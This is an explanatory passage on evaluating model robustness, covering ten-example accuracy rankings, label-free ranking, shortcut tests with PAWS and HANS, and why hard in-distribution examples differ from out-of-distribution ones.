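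Singhal and colleagues compared two approaches. One measured accuracy on the ten examples. The other estimated how much each word contributed to a model's answer and checked whether the model seemed to be following a known shortcut. On an artificial trial dataset, accuracy on ten examples ordered pairs of models correctly 90% to 95% of the time, and the best word-based method did so 93% to 95% of the time. On PAWS and HANS, the word-based methods sometimes revealed finer differences, but when models had different designs, those differences didn't always indicate which one would score higher. The researchers conclude that accuracy on a few examples is a quick and reliable guide.

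A ten-example test ranks two models reliably mainly when their accuracies are far apart. If their true accuracies are 85% and 34%, the better model will almost always score higher. If they are 85% and 80%, and the models' errors are independent, the better model will score higher only about half the time. The two will tie in 23% of samples, and the worse model will score higher in the other 27%.

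Ranking models without any labels is riskier. Fewer than half of the label-free methods that Yu and colleagues tested ranked models well on image datasets whose distribution shift came from how people collected the data.

### Choosing a set of tests

A developer can start by plotting candidate models' out-of-distribution scores against their in-distribution accuracy. If the points lie close to a rising line, the out-of-distribution test ranks the models much as in-distribution accuracy does, although it still shows how much accuracy to expect after the shift. The plot should include models that differ in training length and method, because a narrow selection can hide a trade-off between the two scores.

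When a shortcut is known, splitting the ordinary test set as Štefánik and colleagues did is an easy and direct way to test for it, provided the set contains enough examples on which the shortcut fails. QQP has too few such examples for the word-overlap shortcut, so testing that shortcut properly requires a purpose-built set such as PAWS.

Harder examples from the ordinary source can't replace out-of-distribution examples in a robustness test. *OODBench* (2026) measured how much vision-language models' scores fell on hard images and on out-of-distribution ones. The models' losses on different samples of hard images were correlated above 0.9. Their losses on hard and out-of-distribution images had a correlation of −0.65, so the models that lost most on one tended to lose less on the other.

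When tests of different shifts disagree, averaging their results can hide which model is better for a particular use. Teney and colleagues recommend tracking several measures, such as performance on multiple distributions. For example, OPT would be a better choice than OLMo 2 for text like SciTail's, but OLMo 2 would be better where a change in word order can reverse the meaning.
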